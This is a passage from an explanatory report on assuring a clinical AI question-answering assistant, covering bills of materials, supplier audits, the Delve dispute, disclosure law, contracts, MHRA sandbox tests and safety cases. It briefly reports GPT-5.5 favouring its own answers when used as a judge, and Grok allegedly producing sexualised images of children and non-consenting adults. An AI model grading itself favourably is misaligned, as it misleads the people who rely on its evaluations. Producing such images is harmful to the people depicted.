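Critics worry that companies will fill in forms instead of making their products safer. The US government made a similar argument in January 2026 when it scrapped its rules on how federal agencies check software suppliers. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) wrote that the rules had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", but gave no figures for the cost or the security lost. The memo still keeps the duty to maintain a complete inventory of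 software and hardware, and lets agencies require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, Vought wants that SBOM to describe the live environment.

The placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face are better evidence for the objection, because they show that a field can be filled in and still be useless in nearly every case. A hospital that required a minimum score could make this worse by rewarding suppliers for filling in more fields, whatever they contain.

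Supporters reply that even a partial bill speeds up the search for affected products. Their usual example is Log4j, a free logging library used in thousands of programs. Researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in December 2021. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) argues that organisations with an SBOM could quickly find out whether they had the vulnerable version, but doesn't measure the benefit.

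The official review offers little support for that account. For the *CSRB Review*, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that many companies could not quickly locate the vulnerable code, and that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. According to the software company Tidelift, no SBOM users told the board they had used their SBOMs to find the code. The board blamed missing version numbers, inconsistent fields and a lack of software to read the files.

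So the bills failed because they lacked the details needed for a search, which suggests that a short bill with accurate names and versions would have been more useful than a long one without them. Four days after the disclosure, CISA started a public list of affected products, which the Cyber Safety Review Board describes as well received. This reception shows that responders valued having something to search, but researchers and vendors compiled the list during the emergency, so it isn't evidence for the value of bills prepared in advance.

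The more recent evidence is also indirect. In tests by Radanliev and colleagues, automation cut the analyst's time for each round of checks from 110 minutes to 41, but these were routine checks in a research system. A hospital's response to an attack could go very differently.

Even so, partial bills seem worth having as long as nobody treats a missing entry as proof of safety. Suppose the invented hospital has bills for 25 of its 40 products when the next attack on a gateway library becomes public. It can search those 25 in minutes and start calling the suppliers of the other 15. If a bill is marked incomplete and doesn't list the library, the hospital calls that supplier too.

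The hospital can also discourage empty paperwork by checking a few entries itself. If 30 of the 300 entries in the invented assistant's bill were false, and the hospital picked 20 at random and asked the maker for evidence of each, it would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false entry:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A random sample could easily miss a single wrong guideline edition, so a pharmacist should check the entries behind high-risk doses every time.

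## What vendor certificates, documents and contracts establish

A hospital can ask the maker of the invented assistant for the evidence behind 20 entries in the assistant's bill of materials, but it can't inspect the model vendor's offices or test its servers. Suppliers instead offer vendor assurance, which can be a statement, certificate, audit report or contract promise about their organisation or the part they supply. To judge any of these, the hospital needs to know what it covers, over what period, who checked it and what claim it supports.

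### One audit report, read closely

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls, such as access reviews and encryption, that a service company uses to protect its customers' information. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

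Most companies show their SOC 2 reports only to customers, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is public. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The report covers only the security of one platform on which METR runs those tests. It excludes developers' sandboxes and the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. On 16 December 2025, the auditor, Insight Assurance, signed an opinion on the controls as they stood on 1 August. It concluded that their design was suitable, provided that they operated effectively and Amazon applied the controls expected of it.

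These limits are normal, and the report states them, but because of them a customer would also need Amazon's own report, which METR reviews at least once a year. The invented assistant has a longer chain of companies, from the product maker to the model vendor to the vendor's cloud provider, and each company's report may not cover the next company.

Companies often claim more for their SOC 2 reports than the reports support. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification, because one report may cover security alone and another may add up to four more subjects, such as privacy. Yet Langfuse's *SOC 2 Type II Compliance* page lists the company's status as "Certified". Langfuse makes open-source software for monitoring LLM products, and the audit covered its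 hosted cloud service. A product maker that runs the software on its own servers can't rely on the audit for those servers.

The table applies the four questions to documents that the invented hospital might receive. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security, and ISO 42001 is the equivalent for AI. A system card is a vendor's account of a model's abilities, risks and test results. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a business associate agreement when a company handles patients' information for a hospital, so the agreement would matter only if the maker sold the assistant in the United States.

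| Document | Object | Period | Who checked it | Claim it supports | Still unsupported for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Chosen controls on a named system | Usually 3 to 12 months in the past | A licensed accountant | The controls worked during that period | Today's release contains no malware |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Security management within a stated scope | Usually three years, with yearly checks | A certification body | The organisation has a process for handling security risks | Nobody has altered a dosing protocol |
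| ISO 42001 certificate | AI management within a stated scope | Usually three years, with yearly checks | A certification body | The organisation has a process for handling AI risks | The assistant's answers are right |
| System card | A model, before it becomes part of a product | The dates of the tests | Mostly the vendor | The model gave these results in these tests | The model keeps the kidney limit when it answers from EG41 |
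| Business associate agreement | Patients' information | The length of the contract | Nobody, unless someone audits it | The company has promised to protect the information | The company keeps its promise |
| Penetration-test summary | The systems that testers could attack | Days or weeks | Usually a firm that the vendor paid | The testers found these weaknesses | A library that the maker added later is safe |

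An ISO 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI work. This certificate is probably the easiest to misread, because a buyer may take "certified for AI" to mean that somebody tested the AI. A company could follow its process faithfully, record that omitted warnings are a serious risk, and still sell an assistant that omits them.

None of the six documents would normally cover the corpus, so the hospital could collect all of them from every supplier and still not know whether the index holds edition 3 or edition 4 of EG41.

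### The dispute over Delve

When attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway library in March 2026, LiteLLM's enterprise page described the company as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, according to TechInformed. TechCrunch had reported that Delve, a start-up that sells audit preparation software, handled the earlier certification work. Less than a week before the attack, an anonymous author had accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of customers.

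DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, writes as an employee of one of those customers. By this account, Delve's platform supplied prewritten minutes of board meetings that never took place, three prewritten security incidents and ten default risks, which the customer only had to accept. Before the customer had done any work, the platform also produced a public page of security measures, which listed data-recovery exercises that the customer never carried out. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without independent testing.

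Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. Delve says that it only organises evidence, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes the minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and edit. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network.

The strongest published evidence for the accusation comes from leaked SOC 2 reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a text analysis that found nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 reports. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, with the same word missing from one sentence.

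Shared wording doesn't prove that nobody did the tests. Auditors' opinions follow a standard form, and Delve argues that customers who adopt a standard set of controls will have similar reports. Identical tests would be harder to explain, since a hospital supplier and a games company face different risks. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), accountants who review other firms' work should compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Audits that match because nobody tailored them to the client do not meet professional standards.

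Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped all automation related to audits. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. If true, this would be a serious offence, but it would not show whether the leaked reports were sound.

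A notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page says the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. It doesn't name Delve or report any finding. The AICPA can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), the Minnesota accountancy society's notes for reviewers, had already warned of the general risk that auditors might rely too heavily on SOC 2 software.

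If a compliance report is unsound, the company's controls are unproven but may still exist. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) makes this point for one Delve customer and states that the customer's controls operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a buyer would need new evidence to confirm it.

### What a buyer can check

The hospital should first ask for the full report instead of accepting a badge on a website. It can then look up the auditor's licence and ask the supplier who designed the tests and whether the auditor has a business relationship with the platform that collected the evidence. IANS also suggests asking how many clients the auditor takes on each year. A hospital with forty suppliers can use the peer reviewers' method of comparing reports from the same audit firm.

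Low prices and fast turnaround are warning signs, though a buyer seldom sees the price. DeepDelver describes a quote that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included at no extra charge. Pawlicki criticises vendors that promise quick reports at very low flat rates, because such offers imply that every audit is the same.

The hospital can ask the certification body named on an ISO certificate whether it issued the document. ANAB, an American organisation that accredits such bodies, publishes notices of fraudulent certificates. In a 2020 case, certificates for a Canadian valve company named a real certification body that had never issued them. Those certificates were for ISO 9001, a quality standard, but the same check works for ISO 27001.

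### Why a sound report would not have cleared LiteLLM

Even if an auditor had examined LiteLLM's controls for the six months to February 2026 and correctly found that they all worked, anyone who installed the library on the morning of 24 March could still have received malware.

An audit report that covered the date of an attack might not reveal it either. In October, an attacker used another stolen token to approve malware, which then passed through LiteLLM's own release process. If LiteLLM had made 250 releases that year and an auditor had checked the approvals for a random 25, the auditor would have had a 10% chance of picking the malicious release, and even then would have found an approval on file.

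Still, a good audit might have made the March attack less likely. An auditor who asked which programs could read the publishing passwords could have learned that the security scanner shared an environment with them. TechInformed points out that SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing vendors, which lets an auditor report weaknesses in that area. But the audited company describes its own controls, and an auditor can test them all without finding every route an attacker might take.

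LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification again, using independent auditors and a different compliance platform, Vanta. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the recertification was complete. The notice doesn't name the auditor, give the period covered or mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page also mentions only SOC 2 in its answer about audits and certificates. A customer who needs the ISO certificate should therefore ask about it and check whether the SOC 2 period includes October.

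### When the supplier's own figures are in doubt

Certificates at least involve an outside party, which accuracy figures in sales brochures often don't. The best-known dispute over such figures in medical AI, between the attorney general of Texas and the Dallas company Pieces Technologies, ended in a settlement in September 2024. Pieces sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. The attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

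Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor confirm them. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose the maker of the invented assistant reviewed $n$ randomly chosen answers and found no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, it would need

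$$(1 - 0.00001)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 300{,}000$$

Reviewing 300,000 answers at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours. A hospital that sees a hallucination rate based on that many answers should ask how many of them people checked, who checked them and what counted as severe. The definition matters as much as the number. For example, a hallucination rate would miss an answer that gives the right dose of examplaban but leaves out the kidney limit, because the assistant made nothing up.

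State officials are still using consumer law to challenge safety claims. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over the Grok chatbot on 23 November, alleging that the companies behind it told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and non-consenting adults. The lawsuits do not concern medicine, and the allegations are unproven. But Virginia's claim rests entirely on misrepresentation and concealment, so a supplier's safety statements can themselves have legal consequences. The hospital should save a dated copy of any figure that influenced its purchase.

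### What the law makes suppliers disclose

Legal duties to disclose are narrower than a hospital might expect, and some of the information goes only to regulators.

| Rule | Who discloses | Who receives it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill of materials for "cyber devices" | The device's maker | The Food and Drug Administration | In force since March 2023 |
| US "source attributes" for predictive tools | Developers of certified health-record software | The software's users | Duty ends on 28 December 2026 |
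| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model vendor | Companies that build on the model; regulators on request | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The product maker | Deployers and regulators | 2 August 2027 for medical devices in the 2024 text |

The American device rule would help the hypothetical hospital only indirectly, so a hospital that wants its own copy of the bill of materials should ask for it in the contract. The expiring health-record rule never covered an assistant that works outside the certified software.

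The EU rule for general-purpose models is the most useful one for the product maker because it applies to the company that knows most about the hosted model. The vendor has to write documentation for companies that build on the model, including its release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. These details could replace some of the "unknown" entries in the maker's record, though the vendor may protect trade secrets and doesn't have to provide a hash of the weights. Vendors of many free, open-source models are exempt. A maker that sells only in England may have no right to the documentation, but it can easily ask for a copy if the vendor has already written it for European customers.

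The duties for high-risk systems will apply to the invented assistant if the maker sells it in the EU as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The maker would then have to keep a technical file for regulators and give hospitals instructions that cover the product's purpose, accuracy and limits. Suppliers of many of its parts would have to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the maker needs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for medical devices to August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, they do not bind anyone. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7 elements overlap with the Act's technical documentation, so a company that prepares an AI bill of materials now would be doing some of that work early.

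### What a contract can add

When the law does not impose a duty on a vendor, the hospital can write it into the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's April 2026 guide has the most detailed list of such duties for healthcare. The guide is American, voluntary and not intended as legal advice, but an English hospital could adapt most of it.

The guide recommends that the hospital ask each supplier, before signing a contract, for an SBOM and an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents, that identify which AI functions are switched on and which outside models and services they depend on. The hospital should also ask about earlier model failures, bias incidents and recalls, and call existing healthcare customers to compare their experience with the supplier's claims. It should ask the same questions about products already in use, because an update to a medical device or records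 system can add AI features without a new purchase.

The guide matches the depth of these questions to the risk. It rates decision support as medium risk if clinicians make the final decision, and automated dosing recommendations as high risk. The invented assistant could fit either description, since it quotes doses but a doctor makes the final decision. The hospital doesn't have to choose between the ratings, because both require the same enhanced assessment.

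Several of the suggested clauses need changes before they suit a product built on someone else's model and someone else's guidelines:

| Subject | What the guide suggests | Difficulty with the invented assistant | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change notice | For example, 30 days for ordinary updates and 72 hours for security patches | The old kidney limit would stay on screen for a month | Guideline updates follow a separate, faster procedure |
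| Rejecting updates | The hospital may delay or refuse them | The model vendor will eventually retire the old version | The maker keeps a tested fallback model |
| Rollback | The supplier helps restore an earlier version | Last month's release contains edition 3 of EG41 | Withdrawn advice stays blocked after a rollback |
| Subcontractors | A full list, notice of changes and a right to reject some | The hospital can't choose the model vendor's cloud provider | The hospital may refuse a new model vendor or relay service |
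| Incidents | Notice within, for example, 24 to 48 hours | The maker may wait weeks for the vendor's explanation | The clock starts at the first reasonable suspicion |
| End of life | At least 12 to 18 months' notice | The hosted model retires in August 2027, in about eight months | The promise covers the product, and the maker bears the cost of changing models |

Requiring 72 hours' notice before a security patch could also do harm. If the maker finds malware in its gateway library, it should remove the library at once and tell the hospital afterwards.

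The maker can only promise what its suppliers allow, so it should try to get matching terms from them, but a small company has little bargaining power with a large model vendor. If the vendor won't promise notice of changes to its servers or filters, the maker should tell the hospital this and commit to regular tests that might detect such changes.

The guide also recommends a right to audit security controls. The hospital could use that right at the product maker's office, for example to watch someone trace a displayed dose back to the published guideline. A large model vendor is unlikely to admit every hospital whose doctors use its model indirectly. For that vendor, an independent report is a reasonable substitute if the contract specifies the report's scope and requires a new one each year.

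The guide lists the confidentiality of test results and performance metrics among the terms to negotiate. But a broad confidentiality clause could stop a hospital that found missing kidney limits from warning another hospital with the same product. The guide says a contract must not limit reports of safety events to regulators. The invented hospital should extend that exception to warnings sent to other users.

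### Why vendors hold information back

Officials have accepted security as a reason for keeping a bill of materials out of routine filings. According to Morgan Lewis, the US Commerce Department had planned to require importers and manufacturers of connected cars to submit a software or hardware bill of materials each year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule in 2025 dropped this requirement. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and provide the evidence if the department asks.

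The objection is partly right, because a list of old, unpatched libraries would help someone choose an attack on the invented assistant, and the exact rules of its output filter would help someone evade it. But secrecy would not have protected anyone from the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers didn't need to know who their victims were.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a system prompt or a training method than for withholding the edition of a public guideline. The cost of answering hospitals' questions is a real problem for small companies. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's full set of vendor questions fills 15 pages, and a maker with forty hospital customers could face forty versions of it. A standard bill of materials should reduce that work, because the maker can prepare one file for each release and send it to every customer.

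Disclosing the bill of materials under a confidentiality agreement addresses many of these objections. Langfuse already shares its SOC 2 report only with customers on certain plans who request it. The hypothetical hospital could receive the full bill of materials on similar terms, with permission to load it into its own search tools and to keep it after the contract ends.

An independent assessor could read the most sensitive details on the hospital's behalf. The assessor might confirm that the output filter checks every dose and that the system prompt forbids answers from memory, without passing on the text of either. The Delve dispute is a reason for the hospital to choose the assessor and write the questions itself. This would work badly for the software list, because an assessor's report covers only the questions people thought of at the time. When the next malicious library appears,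 the hospital will need a list it can search the same day.

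## Testing the assembled product and tying the results to its bill of materials

Doctors could get a wrong answer from the invented assistant even if their hospital held a complete bill of materials for it and sound reports from every supplier. Suppose a doctor types, "Examplaban dose for DVT? Woman of 88, 45 kg, eGFR 38." An eGFR is the estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually report. The search returns recommendation 2.3 from edition 4 of EG41, which rules out the drug when creatinine clearance is below 30. The model compares the patient's eGFR of 38 with the creatinine clearance limit of 30 and gives the standard dose.

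Creatinine clearance is a different estimate that accounts for the patient's weight. For this patient it is about 22, so she should not have the drug. Yet the guideline is current, the search found the right passage, and the model used only the text it received, as instructed. The output filter also passed the answer, because the 30 in it matches the source. The doctor used a different measure from the one in the guideline, and the maker would find the problem only by testing the whole product with realistic questions.

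### Four levels of test

The maker can test the assistant at four levels, each of which catches faults that the others miss.

| Level | Question for the invented assistant | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Does the search return recommendation 2.3? | How often the right passage is among those sent to the model | The model ignores the passage |
| Faithfulness | Does the source support every statement in the answer? | Share of statements with support | The answer leaves out the kidney limit |
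| Clinical correctness | Is the answer right and complete for this patient? | Ratings by clinicians | Doctors misread a correct answer |
| Use by clinicians | Do doctors make the right decision with it? | Decisions in simulated cases or on a ward | Rare errors |

The answer about the 88-year-old would pass at the first two levels and fail at the third.

Few researchers test at all four. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 studies of healthcare systems that use retrieval. Only 47 tested the search separately, and 41 tested faithfulness. Clinicians or other people rated the output in 94, but just 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. In 140 studies, all the testing took place offline, away from clinical work.

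### What the NICE retrieval study measured

Lewis and colleagues covered the first three levels with their system for searching NICE guidelines. For the retrieval test, a small LLM wrote a question that each passage would answer. On 7,901 of these questions, the best set-up ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

The maker of the invented assistant couldn't rely on the second figure, because its product sends only three passages to the model. The questions were probably also easier than a ward doctor's, since the LLM was given the passage when it wrote each one. Lewis and colleagues found that poor results generally came from questions that weren't specific enough, and doctors' questions are often short.

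For the other two levels, the researchers used 70 questions with reference answers. Seven NHS clinicians gave each answer one point if it was complete and half a point if it was partial, and separately marked it safe or unsafe. An LLM scored faithfulness.

| Model, with retrieval | Faithfulness | Clinicians' accuracy score | Unsafe answers per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1.0 |
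| o4-mini | 99.5% | 96.6% | 3.0 |

The model with the slightly higher faithfulness score gave three times as many unsafe answers. Most of these left out key details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, and the faithfulness score doesn't measure completeness. The LLM that did the scoring also marked down a correct answer about thyroid tests because it misread the indentation in the guideline.

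The system's accuracy was 98.7%, but one unsafe answer in 70 would mean about 14 in every 1,000 if ward questions were similar, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Each test question drew on a single guideline, whereas a real patient may need several. The researchers didn't test whether the system would decline questions that no guideline covers. No one used it to treat patients, so the study doesn't reach the fourth level.

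### SmartGuideline in the regulator's sandbox

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, a controlled setting in which companies and the regulator try out products that existing rules don't fit well. One of the first products was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidelines and part of the British National Formulary. SmartGuideline is the closest published parallel to the invented assistant.

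MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three sets of tests. In the first, doctors put clinical questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which one they were using. Reviewers counted hallucinations and omissions. An omission meant the system gave no answer or wrongly reported that it lacked the information.

| Version tested | System | Hallucinations | Omissions |
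|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 6 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 | 3 of 436 |

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the early version's omissions as 35 of 333, which is 10.5%, so the rate was either 8.5% or 10.5%. It fell sharply in the later version in either case. Part of the improvement came from the change in corpus, because many of the questions were about drugs and the early version had only NICE guidelines to search. The wording of a question still affected whether the later version answered it. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer to a question about the "referral criteria".

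The pilot report rates these omissions as carrying no clinical risk, since a doctor who gets no answer has nothing to act on. That rating seems too low if the doctor is alone at night and needs the answer. Participants in the MHRA's workshop also argued that missing information can do as much harm as a hallucination, especially when nobody knows it is missing. An answer that gave a dose of examplaban without its kidney limit would probably not be counted in either column of the table. AutoMedica's plan named the rate of accurate answers as the main measure of effectiveness, but the report doesn't give that rate.

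Zero hallucinations in 436 answers is a good result, though it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or one in 145. AutoMedica had calculated that it needed at least 406 answers to detect a difference from ChatGPT-4o, assuming ChatGPT-4o hallucinated about 5% of the time, but measuring a rare error takes many more answers.

In the second set of tests, SmartGuideline answered 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording of its answers varied, but their average similarity in meaning was 94% on one automated measure and 97% on another. For a product that quotes doses, these scores are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the old and new versions of recommendation 2.3 would also score as almost the same. The maker of the invented assistant should therefore also compare the numbers and conditions in repeated answers.

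In the third, 19 trainee GPs tried the product. All felt that its answers had moderate or strong support from clinical consensus, and 28% saw some potential for bias, mainly because of the guidelines themselves. These were opinions after one session, so they don't show whether the trainees would have treated patients better using it.

The MHRA concluded that its guidance should encourage retrieval and similar safeguards, and that companies should openly weigh fewer hallucinations against more omissions. It also stressed monitoring after launch, because rare hallucinations may not appear in earlier tests. The results support using retrieval rather than a chatbot alone. But AutoMedica compared its own product with a general model from 2024 that had no guidelines to search, so a hospital can't tell from these results whether SmartGuideline does better than other products that use retrieval.

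### When a safeguard works only in the laboratory

The Airlock's second phase gave clearer evidence that offline results may not carry over. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of TORTUS, a product that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. One safeguard, which removed hallucinated text, worked both offline and with real consultations. Another blocked attempts to manipulate the model into going beyond its purpose. It did well offline, where testers made such attempts, but had no significant effect in real use because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the model.

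A product can also move beyond its purpose through a series of small changes. Numan, a company with a weight-management assistant, presented features that each carried little risk, such as remembering a user's history and tailoring advice to a health condition. Workshop participants thought that together these features made the product look more like a medical device than a wellness tool. The invented assistant could change in the same way if its maker added memory of earlier questions in one release and access to blood results in the next.

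Participants expected users to check a reliable product less carefully over time, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch. The MHRA suggests watching for indirect signs of this, such as how long people spend reviewing the output. The maker of the invented assistant could track how often doctors open the cited recommendation before acting on a dose, and repeat its simulated cases if they began to do so less often.

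### Specialised tools against general models

A hospital might hope to skip some of this work by choosing whichever product wins published comparisons. In 2026 those comparisons contradicted one another.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Each of 149 American doctors read pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better answer in each pair, without knowing which system had written it. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Gemini and Claude won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21.1 points.

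*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a Nature Medicine study by Oermann and colleagues that found the opposite. General models beat two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 benchmark questions judged by AI models and 100 real questions judged by 12 doctors. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models had been trained on the benchmark answers and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures.

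Feng's study also has a conflict of interest, since OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, planned the analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings.

The source of the questions probably explains some of the disagreement, because each type of product did better on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and they report that the real questions in the other study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. The source can't explain everything, because OpenEvidence also did better in Feng's study on questions from an independent benchmark, though by a smaller margin.

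The choice of judge also affects the results. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models rate the same answers, the models' ratings mostly matched the doctors' on which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. A company that used the same LLM to write and grade answers could easily get inflated scores.

Regulatory certification doesn't establish how well a product performs either. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded comparison across several hospitals, ChatGPT-5 Thinking outscored both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in the EU as a medical device.

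These rankings are of limited use to the invented hospital. A system can win most comparisons and still give unsafe answers, and American doctors' questions don't test whether an assistant finds an English hospital's protocols. The results also date quickly. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could record only that they used the version available on 15 June 2026. A hospital that buys it today can't confirm that it is getting the system that won. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in either study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

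### The safety case

The maker needs to connect its own results to the dangers they are supposed to rule out. A safety case does this through a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence supporting each claim.

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires companies that make health IT systems to manage clinical risks, and DCB0160 places similar duties on the organisations that use those systems. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* traces both to the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England describes the standards as mandatory and says they cover clinical decision support systems, so they would apply to the invented assistant.

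Under DCB0129, the maker appoints a clinical safety officer. The officer may run workshops to identify hazards and judge whether the evidence shows that the maker has dealt with them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. The maker also writes a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The maker can add the bill of materials version to every entry.

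One hazard in the invented assistant's log is that a doctor gives examplaban to a patient whose kidneys clear it too slowly. The safety case claims that whenever the assistant gives a dose of the drug, it also states the current kidney limit and applies it correctly. After finding the eGFR problem, the maker told the model to ask for creatinine clearance when a question gives only an eGFR. It then tested release 5.1, which has bill of materials 5.1:

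| Supporting claim | Components it relies on | Test | Result for bill 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns recommendation 2.3, edition 4 | Corpus release 2026-12-01, search index, example-embed 2.1.0, retrieval settings | 300 questions that ward doctors wrote | 299 found it; the assistant declined to answer the other |
| The source supports every statement | example-llm-2026-08-14, system prompt 15, output filter | A pharmacist compares the 299 answers with the source | No unsupported statements |
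| The answer is right and complete for the patient | All of the above | Two clinicians judge the same answers, including 60 to questions with only an eGFR | No unsafe answers |
| Doctors notice the limit and act on it | The whole product, including the screen | 20 doctors decide five simulated cases each | 97 of 100 decisions right |

In the three wrong decisions, the doctor stopped reading after the dose, so the maker changes the system prompt to put the kidney limit first. This creates prompt 16, release 5.2 and a new bill of materials. The second column now shows which results still hold. The retrieval result does, because none of its components changed, but the other three tests used the old prompt, so the maker has to repeat them.

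Each test report should record the bill's hash, the version of the question set, the date and the reviewers. The bill can link to the report by its address, but it can't also contain the report's hash, because adding that would change the bill's own hash, which the report has already recorded.

A safety case can still mislead if it misses a hazard. Nobody would have tested questions that include an eGFR unless a clinician had thought of them or a doctor had reported a wrong answer. The hazard log therefore has to grow as the product is used, and the hospital should be able to add to it.

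The current version of DCB0129 dates from 2018, before products like this existed. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because companies have moved away from "waterfall" development, in which they finish each stage before starting the next. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

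### Which changes trigger which tests

If the maker repeated every test after every change, it would never finish. If it repeated none, its safety case would soon describe a product that no longer existed. The maker and the hospital can agree a rule in advance:

| What changed | Tests to repeat | Who approves | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, including a change that the maker detects without notice | Faithfulness and clinical correctness; use, if answers look different | Safety officers at the maker and the hospital | The new model gives an unsafe answer that the old one avoids |
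| Embedding model, splitting rules or retrieval settings | Retrieval; a sample for clinical correctness | Maker's safety officer | The search misses a high-risk recommendation that it used to find |
| System prompt or output filter | Faithfulness and clinical correctness; use, if the layout of answers changes | Maker's safety officer and a pharmacist | A warning disappears from a high-risk answer |
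| Gateway library or vector database | 50 fixed questions through the whole product | Maker's lead engineer | The model receives different text for the same question |
| Guideline or protocol | Questions about the changed advice | A pharmacist | Block the passage instead, because going back would restore old advice |
| Screen design | Use by clinicians | Safety officers at the maker and the hospital | Doctors miss more warnings than before |
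| New patient group or new function | All four levels | Safety officers at the maker and the hospital | Switch off the new use |

The table sets a minimum. MHRA found that the type of technical change doesn't by itself determine how much the change matters. A new version from the same family of models may be a minor change, while one that reasons differently may be major. Removing a step in which a clinician confirms the result can greatly increase the risk, even if the software barely changes. Small changes can also add up, as Numan's features did, so the maker should repeat all the tests at least once a year even if no single change requires it.

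NHS England has a similar rule in its plan for changes to Safe Summarisation, its tool for drafting discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. Each type of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human approval, and a change can't go ahead if the results miss the agreed thresholds. The thresholds use the same measures the team monitors every day, such as hallucinations and completeness.

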